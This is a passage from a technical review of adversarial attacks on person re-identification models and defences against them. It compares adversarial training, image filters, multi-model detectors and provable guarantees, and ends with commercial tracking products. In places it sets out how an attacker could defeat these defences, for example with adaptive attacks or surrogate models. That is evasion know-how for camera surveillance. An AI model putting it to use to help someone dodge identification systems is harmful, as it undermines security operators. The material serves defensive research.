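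Suppose an anchor picture is at a distance of 0.3 from a picture of the same person and 0.9 from a picture of a stranger, with a margin of 0.3. The triplet loss is zero, so this triplet doesn't change the network in ordinary training. An attack that perturbs the anchor might raise the first distance to 0.8 and lower the second to 0.5. The loss is then 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the next update makes the network less sensitive to that perturbation, so the attack needs a different one when the anchor comes up again.

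Adversarial training for classifiers usually uses the same loss to generate attacks and to update the network. Zhou and colleagues use different losses for these two steps. Their attack targets only feature distances, because these determine the ranking, while the update lowers both the identity loss and the triplet loss.

Adversarial training on triplets also requires choosing which picture to attack. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021), a study of models that learn distances, lets the attacker alter one picture in each pair or triplet. The attack can increase the triplet's loss or, like the self-metric attack, the distance between the altered picture and its original.

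### Attacked pictures made in advance

In an early attempt in 2019, Bai and colleagues trained an ordinary model, used it to attack every training picture, and then trained a new model on the clean and attacked pictures together. On Market-1501, this doubled the training set from 12,936 to 25,872 pictures.

Adversarial training seemed to make a ResNet-50 trained with the identity loss almost immune to I-FGSM. On gallery pictures attacked at 5/255, its mAP rose from 0.37% to 74.14%, while its mAP on clean pictures fell only from 77.52% to 76.69%. The clean-picture mAP of the ResNet-50 trained with the triplet loss fell further, from 67.86% to 59.87%.

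But Bai and colleagues had computed the test attacks on the undefended models, so for the new model these were transferred attacks. It also resisted attacks made on the other three undefended models, scoring between 70% and 73%, compared with 25% to 39% for the ordinary ResNet-50. This is useful protection against an attacker who has only an ordinary model.

The defence fails against an attacker who has the defended model's parameters. *Towards Robust Person Re-Identification by Adversarial Training With Dynamic Attack Strategy* (Wei, Pan and colleagues, 2024) includes the defence in a white-box comparison, which Zhou and colleagues reprint. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the defended model's mAP was 1.41% under I-FGSM and 0.30% under the furthest-negative attack, while an undefended model scored 1.25% and 0.20%. The larger budget can't explain the drop from 74%, since the defence made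 almost no difference at that budget.

A network trained on a fixed set of adversarial images learns to ignore the patterns in that set. Many other small changes to an image can still move its embedding a long way, and an attacker can find them quickly by computing the gradients of the retrained network.

### Fresh attacks for every batch

In 2020, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch moved the attack into the training loop. Their program attacks each batch using the current network, so the attack adapts as the network changes. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, this raised mAP on Market-1501 to 8.57% and rank-1 to 18.14% under the furthest-negative attack.

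Wei and colleagues then varied the perturbation budget during training instead of keeping it constant. Their dynamic attack strategy (DAS) reached 12.70% and 24.85%. Clean mAP was just below 70% with both methods, compared with 78.49% for the undefended model.

### Training against a universal attack

In their 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues returned to attacks made in advance, but used their universal attack, which combines a colour change with a perturbation. They learned the attack on an ordinary IDE model and kept it fixed while they trained the network, using the same kind of trial updates that they had used to learn the attack. Each trial update used 64 real pictures and attacked versions of 32 of them, and they checked the result on clean and attacked pictures of the computer-generated people in PersonX.

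With perturbations of up to 8/255, the defence raised the model's mAP under the combined attack from 0.4% to 31.7%, but lowered its mAP on clean pictures from 78.2% to 75.5%. Training on real pictures without the trial updates gave 10.2% under attack. Mixing in the PersonX pictures raised this to 21.3%, and adding the trial updates raised it to 31.7%. The trial updates also increased training time from 31 to 271 seconds per pass through the training data.

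A universal attack makes the same changes to every picture, so the model had probably trained on the exact changes used in this test. It did worse against a combined attack that Yang and colleagues had learned on PCB (16.9%) or AGW (19.6%). Attacks transferred from another model normally do less damage, so part of the protection seems to be specific to the attack used in training.

The score also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Under the combined attack, mAP was 53.1% at 4/255 but 4.3% at 12/255. The same model had an mAP of 67.1% under Mis-Ranking at 16/255, so it would have seemed nearly immune if tested only with that attack. Based on the searches that still failed, Yang and colleagues suspect that queries showing an extra object, such as a bag or a bicycle, are the hardest to defend.

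### Robustness in the discarded classifier

Zhou and colleagues argue that adversarial training is partly wasted in re-ID, because engineers discard the classifier after training, along with any robustness it has gained.

Their evidence comes from image classification on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on attacked images, froze the part that computes the embedding, and retrained only the classifier on clean images. The table gives accuracy in percent, with PGD as the attack.

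| Network | Classifier | Clean pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarially trained | 87.3 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Retrained on clean pictures | 88.1 | 50.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained | 88.8 | 53.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Retrained on clean pictures | 89.2 | 50.2 |

Both networks' accuracy under attack fell by about three points although neither embedding had changed, so some of the robustness must have been in the classifier. But the networks kept about 94% of that accuracy, so nearly all of the robustness was in the embedding. The experiment replaces one classifier with another, whereas a re-ID system uses no classifier and ranks images by distance. No one has yet measured how much robustness a re-ID model loses when engineers discard its classifier.

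An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the loss may be larger in re-ID. They trained their defence with the identity loss and the triplet loss, separately and together. On Market-1501, the identity loss alone gave an mAP of 15.4% under the combined attack, the triplet loss alone gave 26.1%, and the two together gave 31.7%. On DukeMTMC-reID, the identity loss alone gave 3.1% and the triplet loss alone gave 15.3%. The identity loss reaches the embedding only through the classifier, so training can lower it partly by making the classifier more robust, which doesn't help a search. Training can't lower the triplet loss this way because it doesn't depend on the classifier. The triplet loss also trains directly on the distances that the attack targets, which could have contributed to its higher scores.

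Zhou and colleagues also trained one re-ID model on attacks against the classifier's output and another on the furthest-negative attack. The second model had a higher mAP under the self-metric attack (45.38% versus 36.32%) and a slightly higher one under the furthest-negative attack itself (28.38% versus 26.18%). This is good evidence for training on attacks that target distances. It is little evidence of where the robustness is, because a model would probably do better against the kind of attack it trained on even if none of the robustness were in the classifier.

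### Four additions

Zhou and colleagues released a defence in November 2025 and published it in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. It makes four additions to training on the furthest-negative attack. Two are meant to make up for the missing classifier or the limited variety of attacks, and the other two deal with uneven data and unfamiliar people.

Some people have more training pictures than others because they walk past the cameras more often. Zhou and colleagues train a diffusion model to generate pictures of a given person, and use it to bring people with few pictures up to about the average number. Market-1501 has about 17 training pictures per person, so someone with 6 would get about 11 more. If too many of a person's pictures come from one camera, the model also generates pictures in the style of the other cameras. Accuracy then varied less between people than with plain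 adversarial training, but the variation was still large. On Market-1501, the average precision for individual people had a mean of 67.6% and a standard deviation of 22.7 points.

The second addition varies the strength of the attack and softens the labels. The program computes a furthest-negative attack with a budget of 5/255 and eight steps, multiplies the perturbation by 1.5, and blends the result with the clean picture. If *x̂* is the attacked picture and ω is a random number between 0.3 and 0.8, the two operations together give

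$$x_{adv} = x + 1.5\,(1-\omega)\,(\hat{x} - x)$$

The factor that scales the perturbation lies between 0.3 and 1.05. Despite the multiplication by 1.5, the final perturbation is weaker than the original in more than nine cases out of ten, and its average size is about 3.4 brightness levels. Any benefit therefore probably comes from varying the strength, which DAS also does.

The softened label trains the classifier to be slightly unsure. With ω at 0.5 and 750 people in the training set, the target probability is 0.92 for the right person, about 0.005 for the person the attack pulled the picture towards, and 0.0001 for each of the others. The second value is about fifty times the third because the attack has moved the picture in that person's direction. Zhou and colleagues expect the softened label to reduce overfitting, which hard labels of one and zero encourage.

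The third addition is a discriminator, a small network that looks at an embedding and estimates the probability *P* that it comes from a clean picture. It learns by lowering

$$L_D = -\log P(\text{clean embedding}) - \log\bigl(1 - P(\text{attacked embedding})\bigr)$$

while the re-ID network learns to raise this loss. If the discriminator gives 0.9 for a clean picture and 0.1 for an attacked one, the loss is 0.21. If it can only guess and gives 0.5 for both, the loss is 1.39. At that point the embeddings of attacked pictures look like those of clean ones.

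An attacked image's embedding can resemble those of clean images and still match the wrong person. If an attack moved a woman's embedding exactly onto that of another person's clean picture, the discriminator could not detect the attack. The identity and triplet losses have to bring the embedding back to the right person, and Zhou and colleagues give the discriminator's loss a weight of only 0.001 relative to those losses.

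The last addition is meta-learning, which uses the same kind of trial update as Yang and colleagues. The program splits each batch of 64 pictures into 48 for the trial update and 16 for checking it. The people in the smaller group represent the strangers in a real search, although they are all in the training set.

### Where the improvement comes from

The next table gives mAP and rank-1, in percent, for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501. The attacks have full access to the defended model, run for 16 steps with a budget of 8/255, and alter only the queries.

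| Training | No attack | Furthest-negative | Self-metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.49 / 92.01 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.26 |
| Bai and colleagues | 76.85 / 90.97 | 0.30 / 0.36 | 0.45 / 0.39 |
| Bouniot and colleagues | 69.69 / 88.24 | 8.57 / 18.14 | 22.85 / 35.69 |
| DAS | 69.79 / 88.39 | 12.70 / 24.85 | 32.14 / 49.05 |
| Zhou and colleagues, no additions | 67.20 / 88.00 | 28.38 / 52.26 | 45.38 / 68.74 |
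| Zhou and colleagues, all four | 68.50 / 88.21 | 31.99 / 55.17 | 50.13 / 72.60 |

The last row shows the best published result for this test. Its mAP under the furthest-negative attack is 2.5 times that of DAS, but the wrong person still ranks first in 45% of the attacked searches.

Without its four additions, the method of Zhou and colleagues is plain adversarial training with the furthest-negative attack. They describe the 2020 method the same way, but their version scores 28.38% and the 2020 one 8.57%. The full method scores 19.3 points more than DAS, and 15.7 of those points were there before the four additions. The model that Zhou and colleagues trained on attacks against the classifier, a method taken from image classification, also scored more than twice as much as DAS.

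Zhou and colleagues took the older scores from Wei and colleagues and tested only their own models. They trained for 120 epochs on images of 384 by 128 pixels, with a training attack at 5/255, and any of these choices could have raised their scores. Small differences in how the two groups implemented the test attack could have done the same. Running one implementation of the attack on both groups' trained models would show whether the difference in scores comes from the models or the tests.

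Batch size alone has a larger effect than the four additions together. Under the furthest-negative attack, plain adversarial training scored 23.12% mAP with batches of 256 pictures and 30.72% with batches of 32. Its rank-1 with batches of 32 was 55.88%, slightly higher than the full method's main reported rank-1, which came from batches of 64. The additions still helped at every batch size Zhou and colleagues tried, raising mAP from 30.72% to 33.43% with batches of 32.

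The table below shows how many points of mAP each addition contributed at 8/255 when Zhou and colleagues used it alone.

| Addition | Market-1501, furthest-negative | Market-1501, self-metric | DukeMTMC-reID, furthest-negative | DukeMTMC-reID, self-metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | +1.5 | +0.4 | +1.1 | −1.0 |
| Scaled attacks, softened labels | +2.6 | +3.9 | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| Discriminator | +2.0 | +2.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
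| Meta-learning | +1.1 | +1.5 | +1.4 | −1.8 |
| All four | +3.6 | +4.8 | +2.3 | +0.3 |

On Market-1501, the gains from the four additions tested separately under the furthest-negative attack add up to 7.1 points, but combining them gained only 3.6 points, so their effects overlap considerably. On DukeMTMC-reID, each addition on its own made the model slightly worse under the self-metric attack.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, without saying how much the runs varied. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of three would be about 0.8 points above the average, and two equally good methods would often differ by a point. Chance could then easily explain a gain of 1.1 points, but would be unlikely to produce one of 3.6. The full method did beat plain adversarial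 training under the furthest-negative attack on all four datasets they tested, so the additions probably help a little.

The full method improved less on plain adversarial training when the network was deeper. With ResNet-101 on Market-1501, plain adversarial training scored 30.25% under the furthest-negative attack and the full method scored 32.11%. Replacing the ResNet with APNet, the attention network from the white-box tests, gave a larger gain, raising the full method's score to 37.39%. APNet's clean mAP was also higher, at 73.26%.

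### What the defence costs

The defended model is worse at ordinary searches. These are the full method's ResNet-50 scores (mAP and rank-1, in percent) on the four datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary model, no attack | Defended model, no attack | Defended model, furthest-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 78.49 / 92.01 | 68.50 / 88.21 | 31.99 / 55.17 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 68.83 / 83.80 | 55.29 / 75.81 | 26.02 / 43.49 |
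| MSMT17 | 48.10 / 76.63 | 23.38 / 49.78 | 10.58 / 26.65 |
| CUHK03 | 42.98 / 44.43 | 23.99 / 21.57 | 6.05 / 4.00 |

On Market-1501, the defence lowers mAP by ten points but rank-1 by fewer than four, so the first result is usually still right, but the other correct pictures rank lower. On MSMT17, the largest of the four datasets, the defence halves mAP and lowers rank-1 by 27 points. Plain adversarial training did even worse there, with a clean mAP of 18.78%, so the defence's additions to it recovered some of the loss.

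Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. On Market-1501, the defended model loses 9.99 points of mAP on a clean query and gains 31.79 on an attacked one, so its average mAP over all searches is higher only if at least 24% of queries are attacked. On MSMT17, the threshold is 70%. For rank-1 accuracy, the thresholds are 6% on Market-1501 and 50% on MSMT17. Few operators face attacks that often. However, an average may be the wrong measure if the few people who would attack the system are the ones the operator most wants to find.

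Adversarial training probably reduces accuracy because it stops the model from using fine detail. A thin stripe or a faint logo can help to tell two people apart, but an attacker who can change each pixel by only a few brightness levels can fake or erase it. On Market-1501, the accuracy loss was much smaller for the models trained on attacks made in advance. Bai and colleagues' model lost less than a point there, and Yang and colleagues' model lost 2.7 points, though it lost 10.5 on DukeMTMC-reID. Bai's model gained almost no protection against attacks computed from its own parameters. Such protection is harder to judge for Yang's model, because Yang and colleagues describe their test attacks as coming from the ordinary model.

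Training also takes much longer. On Market-1501, Zhou and colleagues' ResNet-50 took 20.7 seconds per epoch with ordinary training, 328.5 with plain adversarial training and 545.5 with the full method. Over 120 epochs, that is about 41 minutes, 11 hours and 18 hours. They call the full method's computational demands comparable to those of plain adversarial training, but it takes two thirds longer. The extra time matters little to an operator, since the model trains once and searches are no slower afterwards.

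### New cameras and transferred attacks

Deployed systems often run on cameras whose images were not in the training data. Zhou and colleagues tested this situation by training on one dataset and searching in another.

| Trained on → tested on | Training | No attack | Furthest-negative, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 → DukeMTMC-reID | Ordinary | 15.08 / 27.65 | 0.15 / 0.13 |
| | Plain adversarial | 16.51 / 29.35 | 4.47 / 10.89 |
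| | Full method | 19.07 / 34.69 | 6.17 / 12.88 |
| DukeMTMC-reID → Market-1501 | Ordinary | 25.18 / 53.47 | 0.31 / 0.42 |
| | Plain adversarial | 19.54 / 45.25 | 6.27 / 17.67 |
| | Full method | 21.87 / 50.12 | 7.87 / 21.91 |

An mAP of 6.17% under attack is of little use to an operator. The change of cameras causes most of the problem, since the same model scores only 19.07% without an attack. The change also reduces robustness, as the attack removed 68% of the mAP of the model trained on Market-1501, compared with 53% for a defended model trained on DukeMTMC-reID itself.

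Both adversarially trained models from Market-1501 also beat the ordinarily trained one on DukeMTMC-reID when there was no attack. A model that ignores fine detail may also ignore some peculiarities of its training cameras. The result was reversed for models trained on DukeMTMC-reID and tested on Market-1501, so this benefit isn't dependable.

The defended model is harder to attack without access to its parameters. Zhou and colleagues computed the three attacks on six ordinary surrogate models and tried them on the defended ResNet-50. Its mAP on Market-1501 was 68.50% without an attack and never fell below 62.5% under these attacks. The attacks computed on a vision transformer were the most harmful, even though the target was a convolutional network.

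Those attacks weren't designed to transfer, however. Bian and colleagues tried MTGA, which is, on a model trained with Bouniot and colleagues' method. Its mAP fell from 69.6% to 40.3%. The other attacks in the comparison did less damage:

| Attack | mAP of the adversarially trained model |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Perturbation by Yang and colleagues | 67.1% |
| Mis-Ranking | 56.1% |
| MUAP | 53.6% |
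| MTGA | 40.3% |

The defence helped, since MTGA had reduced the undefended IDE model to 10.8%. But an attacker who knew nothing about the defended model's parameters still removed 42% of its mAP. Nobody has reported what MTGA does to DAS or to the 2025 defence. None of the surrogates in these tests was adversarially trained. An attacker who suspects that the target is adversarially trained could train a surrogate the same way, which might make the attack transfer better.

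### Attacks the defences have not faced

Zhou and colleagues computed their white-box attacks on the defended model, so their defence passed a test that Bai's failed. Adversarial training also adds nothing to the search that an attacker would have to bypass. Still, all three attacks were older methods made for ordinary models, each run for 16 steps, and one of them, the furthest-negative attack, was also used in training.

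The furthest-negative attack pulls the query towards the most distant person, which works well when the attacker can move the embedding almost anywhere. On a defended model, the same budget moves the embedding less, and the most distant person may be far out of reach. A few strangers who already look like the person in the query may be close enough. An attack aimed at them instead might push mAP well below 31.99% and would be easy to program.

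For classifiers, researchers commonly run a set of attacks with different objectives and automatically chosen step sizes, and count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. Zhou and colleagues cite such a set but did not adapt it to re-ID. An even simpler check would be to use more attack steps and several random starts. Until someone runs these tests, 31.99% is an upper limit on the model's mAP under the worst attack at 8/255.

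A defence can also make a model look safer than it is by disrupting the attacker's gradients. An adversarial picture may still exist within the budget even though the gradients no longer lead to it, and an attacker could find it with a surrogate model whose gradients are intact. Zhou and colleagues note that early defences for classifiers proved unreliable for this reason. *CityGuard* (2026), a system for searching across city cameras, attributes its robustness to graph attention and an adaptive margin, which it says "disrupt gradient-based perturbations". Neither involves adversarial training. Its developers tested it with FGSM and 20-step PGD at 4/255, on 1,000 pictures from Market-1501 and MSMT17.

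One sign of the problem is that a transferred attack does more damage than a white-box one. Zhou and colleagues' own defence shows the normal pattern, with an mAP of at least 62.5% under transferred attacks and 31.99% under the strongest white-box attack. The results in *CityGuard* would be comparable with theirs only if it also tested both kinds of attack and used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

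Defences for transformers are at an earlier stage. In *RobusTReID*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformer re-ID models on clean and attacked pictures together, with partly separate paths for the two. The model builds the embedding of an attacked picture using an extra learned input and a compact set of position codes. They report better resistance to several types of attack without an obvious loss of accuracy on clean pictures. Separate paths could well reduce that loss, because the clean path doesn't have to discard fine detail. In a real search, though, the system isn't told whether a query is clean, and an attacker with full access would target whichever path it uses.

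Fixing one weakness can also make another worse. Gong and colleagues trained a model to be less sensitive to colour and found that attacks then did more damage to its response to outlines. They added sketches to the training pictures to help the model learn outlines better, and the attack noise became weaker in their example. A second stage of their defence processes the query at search time, as image filters do.

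None of these studies tested a defended model on patches or printed clothing. Training against small changes to every pixel may not protect a model from these attacks. Zhou and colleagues' training attack starts with a limit of 5 brightness levels, while a printed patch can change part of a shirt by 200 levels. A simple first test would be to paste the patches from *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* onto Market-1501 queries and search with a defended ResNet-50, which requires no printing.

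## Filtering pictures and detecting attacks

An operator who buys a finished re-ID model may be unable to retrain it. They can still filter each query before it reaches the model, or check the search results for signs of an attack.

### Four simple filters

Colour-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. With eight levels instead of 256, each level covers a range of 32, so a perturbation that changes 100 to 108 disappears because both values round to the same level. But a perturbation that changes 124 to 132 crosses a border between levels, and rounding increases the difference from 8 to 32. If the picture's values cover the scale evenly, a change of 8 crosses a border a quarter of the time, so rounding concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels but leaves the average change at 8.

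Median smoothing replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood, for example a square of nine pixels. In an even grey area, a change to one pixel disappears because the other eight keep the median the same. If five of the nine values rise by eight levels, the median also rises by eight levels. The filter therefore removes fine grain but keeps broad shapes.

JPEG compression divides the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most heavily because people hardly notice them, so it may round a faint, grainy perturbation to zero.

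Random resizing, called randomisation in papers on attacks, changes the picture's size by a random amount and pads the edges. An attacker computes a perturbation for exact pixel positions, but resizing shifts and blends those pixels in a way the attacker can't predict.

### How much accuracy the filters recover

Zhou and colleagues list results for colour-depth reduction and median smoothing, which they took from the 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues. The table gives mAP and rank-1, in percent, for an ordinary ResNet-50 on Market-1501. The attacks have a budget of 8/255.

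| Filter | No attack | Furthest-negative | Self-metric | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.49 / 92.01 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.26 | 1.25 / 1.95 |
| Colour-depth reduction | 77.46 / 91.54 | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.31 / 0.24 | 1.03 / 1.40 |
| Median smoothing | 78.55 / 91.95 | 0.68 / 0.89 | 3.57 / 4.84 | 3.77 / 6.41 |
| Both | 77.22 / 90.06 | 1.33 / 2.08 | 6.98 / 10.15 | 6.31 / 11.58 |

The filters hardly affect ordinary searches, but they recover very little accuracy under attack. With both filters, the furthest-negative attack leaves an mAP of 1.33% and a rank-1 of 2.08%, whereas the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 keeps 31.99% and 55.17%. The filters do somewhat better against the self-metric attack, perhaps because it doesn't pull the query towards another person.

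Bian and colleagues tested JPEG compression and random resizing against attacks made without access to the target model. The target was BOT, a ResNet-based model trained on Market-1501. They later repeated the test with AP-Attack, their attack on descriptions of clothing. The mAP scores below are in percent. The scores without a filter come from separate tests of the same model, so differences of a point or two may mean little.

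| Attack | No filter | Random resizing | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 84.6 | 83.8 |
| Perturbation by Yang and colleagues | 26.3 | 67.8 | 57.9 |
| MUAP | 42.9 | 48.5 | 57.4 |
| Mis-Ranking | 46.3 | 43.3 | 51.2 |
| MTGA | 24.3 | 26.3 | 31.8 |
| AP-Attack | 22.0 | 26.6 | 27.8 |

Under MTGA, mAP is 31.8% with JPEG and 26.3% with random resizing, both much higher than 1.33%, but most of the difference was there before any filtering. MTGA's generator had no access to BOT and left it with an mAP of 24.3%, while the furthest-negative attack used the target's own gradients and left only 0.20%. JPEG recovered 7.5 of the 61.1 points that MTGA removed, and random resizing recovered 2.0. An attack with full access also tends to move the query much further than necessary, so it can still ruin the search after losing part of its perturbation.

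The perturbation by Yang and colleagues is the exception, since random resizing recovered most of the accuracy it had removed. It also transferred worst to other architectures, leaving LSRO, a DenseNet model, with an mAP of 68.6%. A model with a filter acts like a slightly different model, so a perturbation that depends on the details of one network is likely to fail against both filtered models and other architectures. For the same reason, attacks designed to transfer should survive filtering better. The test did not include Yang and colleagues' universal colour change, which shifts whole garments evenly and would probably pass through both filters.

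The filters didn't stop attacks on infrared searches either. Bian and colleagues report mean drop rates of 18.1% to 41.0% for their modality unified attack against filtered systems. Without filters, the rates were 24.4% to 62.7%, though these were measured partly on other models.

### Large patches and printed clothes

These filters should do little against a large visible patch. A black stripe 20 pixels wide on a white shirt is still black after colour-depth reduction, and a median filter over nine pixels changes only its corners. JPEG compression preserves coarse shapes, and resizing makes the stripe only slightly wider or narrower. A filter strong enough to remove the stripe would also remove logos, bags and other details that help the model tell people apart.

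A patch detector would instead look for a suspicious region and cover it. There appears to be no published patch detector for re-ID. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested several patch defences for the networks that draw boxes around people, digitally and with real clothes. One set of clothes defeated several of the defences. The patterns covered the clothes, so a defence that blanked out the whole pattern would also blank out most of the person, leaving a re-ID model little to match.

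### Redrawing the picture

Purification means trying to reconstruct the clean picture. *FaceGuard* (2020) describes a network for face recognition that estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. Training keeps the estimate small so that the face changes little. A second network flags attacked faces.

Newer methods use diffusion models. The best known, DiffPure, adds enough noise to the picture to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. According to *Fragile by Design* (2025), a study of image generation, these methods work with any downstream model without retraining it.

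Nobody seems to have published a test of diffusion purification on re-ID. Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, but only to produce extra training pictures. Pedestrian crops may be hard to purify because they are so small. Noise that hides a perturbation may also hide a faint stripe on a shirt, and the diffusion model might then generate a plausible shirt that matches a different person's. A useful test would measure accuracy on both clean and attacked queries, and would let the attacker compute gradients through the purifier.

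### A detector that compares several models

An operator can also leave the query unchanged and look for signs of an attack in the results. *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) presented the first such detector for re-ID. It relies on the fact that a clean query usually lies in a tight cluster of similar pictures, whereas an attacked query often ends up between clusters, where its nearest neighbours are far away and have little in common.

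The detector works as follows:

1. Up to four re-ID models with different architectures search the gallery with the same query, and each returns its 15 closest pictures.
2. For each model, the program measures the similarity between the query and each of the 15 pictures.
3. It measures the similarity between every two of the 15 pictures, which gives 105 values.
4. For each picture, it calculates the share of the other models that also returned it. If two of the other three did, the value is 0.67.
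5. A small neural network takes all these values, 540 for four models, and classifies the query as clean or attacked.

This last network learns from clean and attacked queries. Half of the queries in the main tests were attacked. On Market-1501, the detector classified 98.5% of queries correctly when the attack was Mis-Ranking and 99.6% when it was advPattern. On DukeMTMC-reID, the figures were 95.3% and 99.7%. Wang and colleagues pasted the advPattern designs onto the queries digitally and left the gallery clean. In a real trial, the wearer's gallery pictures would show the pattern too, which could make the results look more consistent.

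The detector also recognised attacks that it hadn't trained on. Wang and colleagues trained it on one of four attacks designed for classifiers (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and CW) and tested it on the other three, with accuracy between 93.7% and 96.9%. They did not test the furthest-negative attack, which would be harder to detect if it moved the query into another person's cluster. The query and its matches would then be consistent, and only inconsistency between models might reveal the attack.

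With four models, the system must compute four embeddings for every query and store and search four sets of gallery embeddings, so the search takes roughly four times as much work. The detector keeps most of the benefit when it uses only the model under attack. In that setup it reached 95.2% against Mis-Ranking on Market-1501, and it adds little work because the system has already computed the embeddings.

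False alarms could be a bigger problem than the extra computation. Suppose the detector correctly classifies 98.5% of both clean and attacked queries, and one query in a thousand is attacked. Among 100,000 queries, it would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks but raise about 1,500 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms would be real. The operator could raise the threshold for an alarm, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

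The benchmark also leaves out clean queries of people who aren't in the gallery. Their closest matches would be strangers who may have little in common, so the detector might wrongly flag these queries as attacks. Even when the detector correctly flags an attack, the operator would still need another picture to find the person.

### Attackers who know about the defence

The tests of filters on re-ID give little evidence of how well the filters work against an attacker who plans for them. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether the attacks in their table took the filters into account. Such an attacker could average the gradients over many random sizes, or replace JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation. The generator in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* already trains its patches under random warping and blurring, which should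 help them survive random resizing.

Wang and colleagues tested their detector against informed attackers. In one test, they modified the CW attack by adding a term that rewards agreement between the query, its matches and the models. This lowered the detector's accuracy by 1.3 points when the attacker knew only the target model's parameters, and by 3.5 points when the attacker knew every model's parameters.

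In the other test, the attacker tried to make every model return the same wrong person. This worked for only 211 of 3,368 queries, and the detector caught 88.6% of those. About 24 queries, or 0.7% of the total, therefore fooled all the models and escaped detection.

These results are encouraging, but neither test establishes the limit of what an informed attacker could do. The second attack extends Bai and colleagues' metric attack to several models, and a better method might succeed far more often. A more demanding test would add the detector's output to the attacker's objective. The counts of shared pictures don't change smoothly, but the attacker could approximate them, much as MUAP approximates ranks by dividing distances into bins.

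### Provable guarantees

A provable guarantee covers every change up to a certain size, including changes made by future attacks. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) gave the first such guarantee for the top result of an image search. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture and averages the copies' embeddings. Two similar pictures have largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their average embeddings can't be far apart.

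Suppose the true match is at a distance of 0.5 from the query and the nearest stranger is at 0.9. The margin *d* is 0.4. If an attack moves the query's embedding by less than half the margin, or 0.2, the true match stays closer than 0.7 and every stranger stays further away than 0.7. For embeddings no longer than one, Wu and colleagues prove that the top result remains correct for any change smaller than

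$$r = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{8}\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The size of a change is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in all colour values. With σ at 1, the highest noise level tested, the example gives a radius *r* of 0.25.

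A change of size 0.25 is far smaller than the attacks on re-ID. Spread evenly over the 24,576 colour values of a 128 by 64 picture, it changes each value by 0.4 brightness levels. An attack that changes every value by 8 levels (8/255) has a size of 4.9, and a patch of 30 by 20 pixels that changes each colour value by half the scale has a size of about 21. Even with the largest possible margin, 2, the radius would be only 1.35.

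The method is also slow. Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took about three minutes. The gallery pictures need averaged embeddings too, so at that speed the 19,732 pictures in Market-1501's gallery would take about 41 days, although small pedestrian crops would run faster. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the search less accurate, and training the model on noisy pictures improved the results. Wu and colleagues tested the method on pictures of products, birds and cars, but not pedestrians.

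The newer method in *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings. It adds a denoiser before the original network and a small correcting network after it, leaving the original unchanged. With σ at 0.5, these additions raised CLIP's average radius from 0.101 to 0.455. Within that radius, the similarity stays above 0.5, but the embedding can still turn by up to 60 degrees. In the earlier example, a turn of 40 degrees was enough to put the stranger first. The paper also derives a stricter guarantee for the top result when a picture is used to search for text.

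They then attacked the protected networks with access to every part. At a perturbation size of 8, well beyond what the guarantee covers, ordinary PGD left 79.8% of CLIP's embeddings with a similarity above 0.5. APGD, a version that adjusts its step size automatically, left only 5.4%.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) instead limits how much the network can stretch distances between pictures. If embeddings never move further than the pictures do, a margin of 0.4 guarantees a radius of 0.2 without any noisy copies. The method is for classifiers that compare an embedding with stored examples, which resembles a gallery search. But the network must be trained under this limit, so the method can't protect an already trained re-ID model, and nobody seems to have tried it on pedestrians.

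## What the tests say about working camera networks

All the re-ID attacks described so far targeted research models, and most were tested with one picture per search. Police and security staff use commercial products, and their cameras give them much more than a single picture.

### Products that match people by clothing and build

Veritone Track finds people in recorded video by their body size, gender, hair, clothing, shoes and accessories, and builds a timeline of a person's movements across cameras. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), it had 400 customers, including police departments and universities across the US. Federal prosecutors began using it in August 2024. It couldn't yet analyse live video, but Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, expected it to within a year.

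Track seems to come directly from re-ID research. Queen Mary University of London reports that Veritone bought the technology of Vision Semantics, a re-ID company founded by one of the university's professors, in 2022 and used it in a product called Tracker. Track is probably Tracker under a later name. Track uses body size, and a Veritone spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the algorithm also uses skin tone to tell people apart, although the university says that re-ID uses no physical characteristics.

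Little of this helps an attacker choose a surrogate model. Pell writes in *AI-powered video forensics solution speeds investigative efforts* that Tracker uses "confidence-based similarity detection". That description is consistent with comparing embeddings, but it doesn't identify the network or its training images. The closest published test is therefore MTGA's attack on new models, datasets and cameras, which cut mAP by about half. A product trained on far more varied footage might be more resistant.

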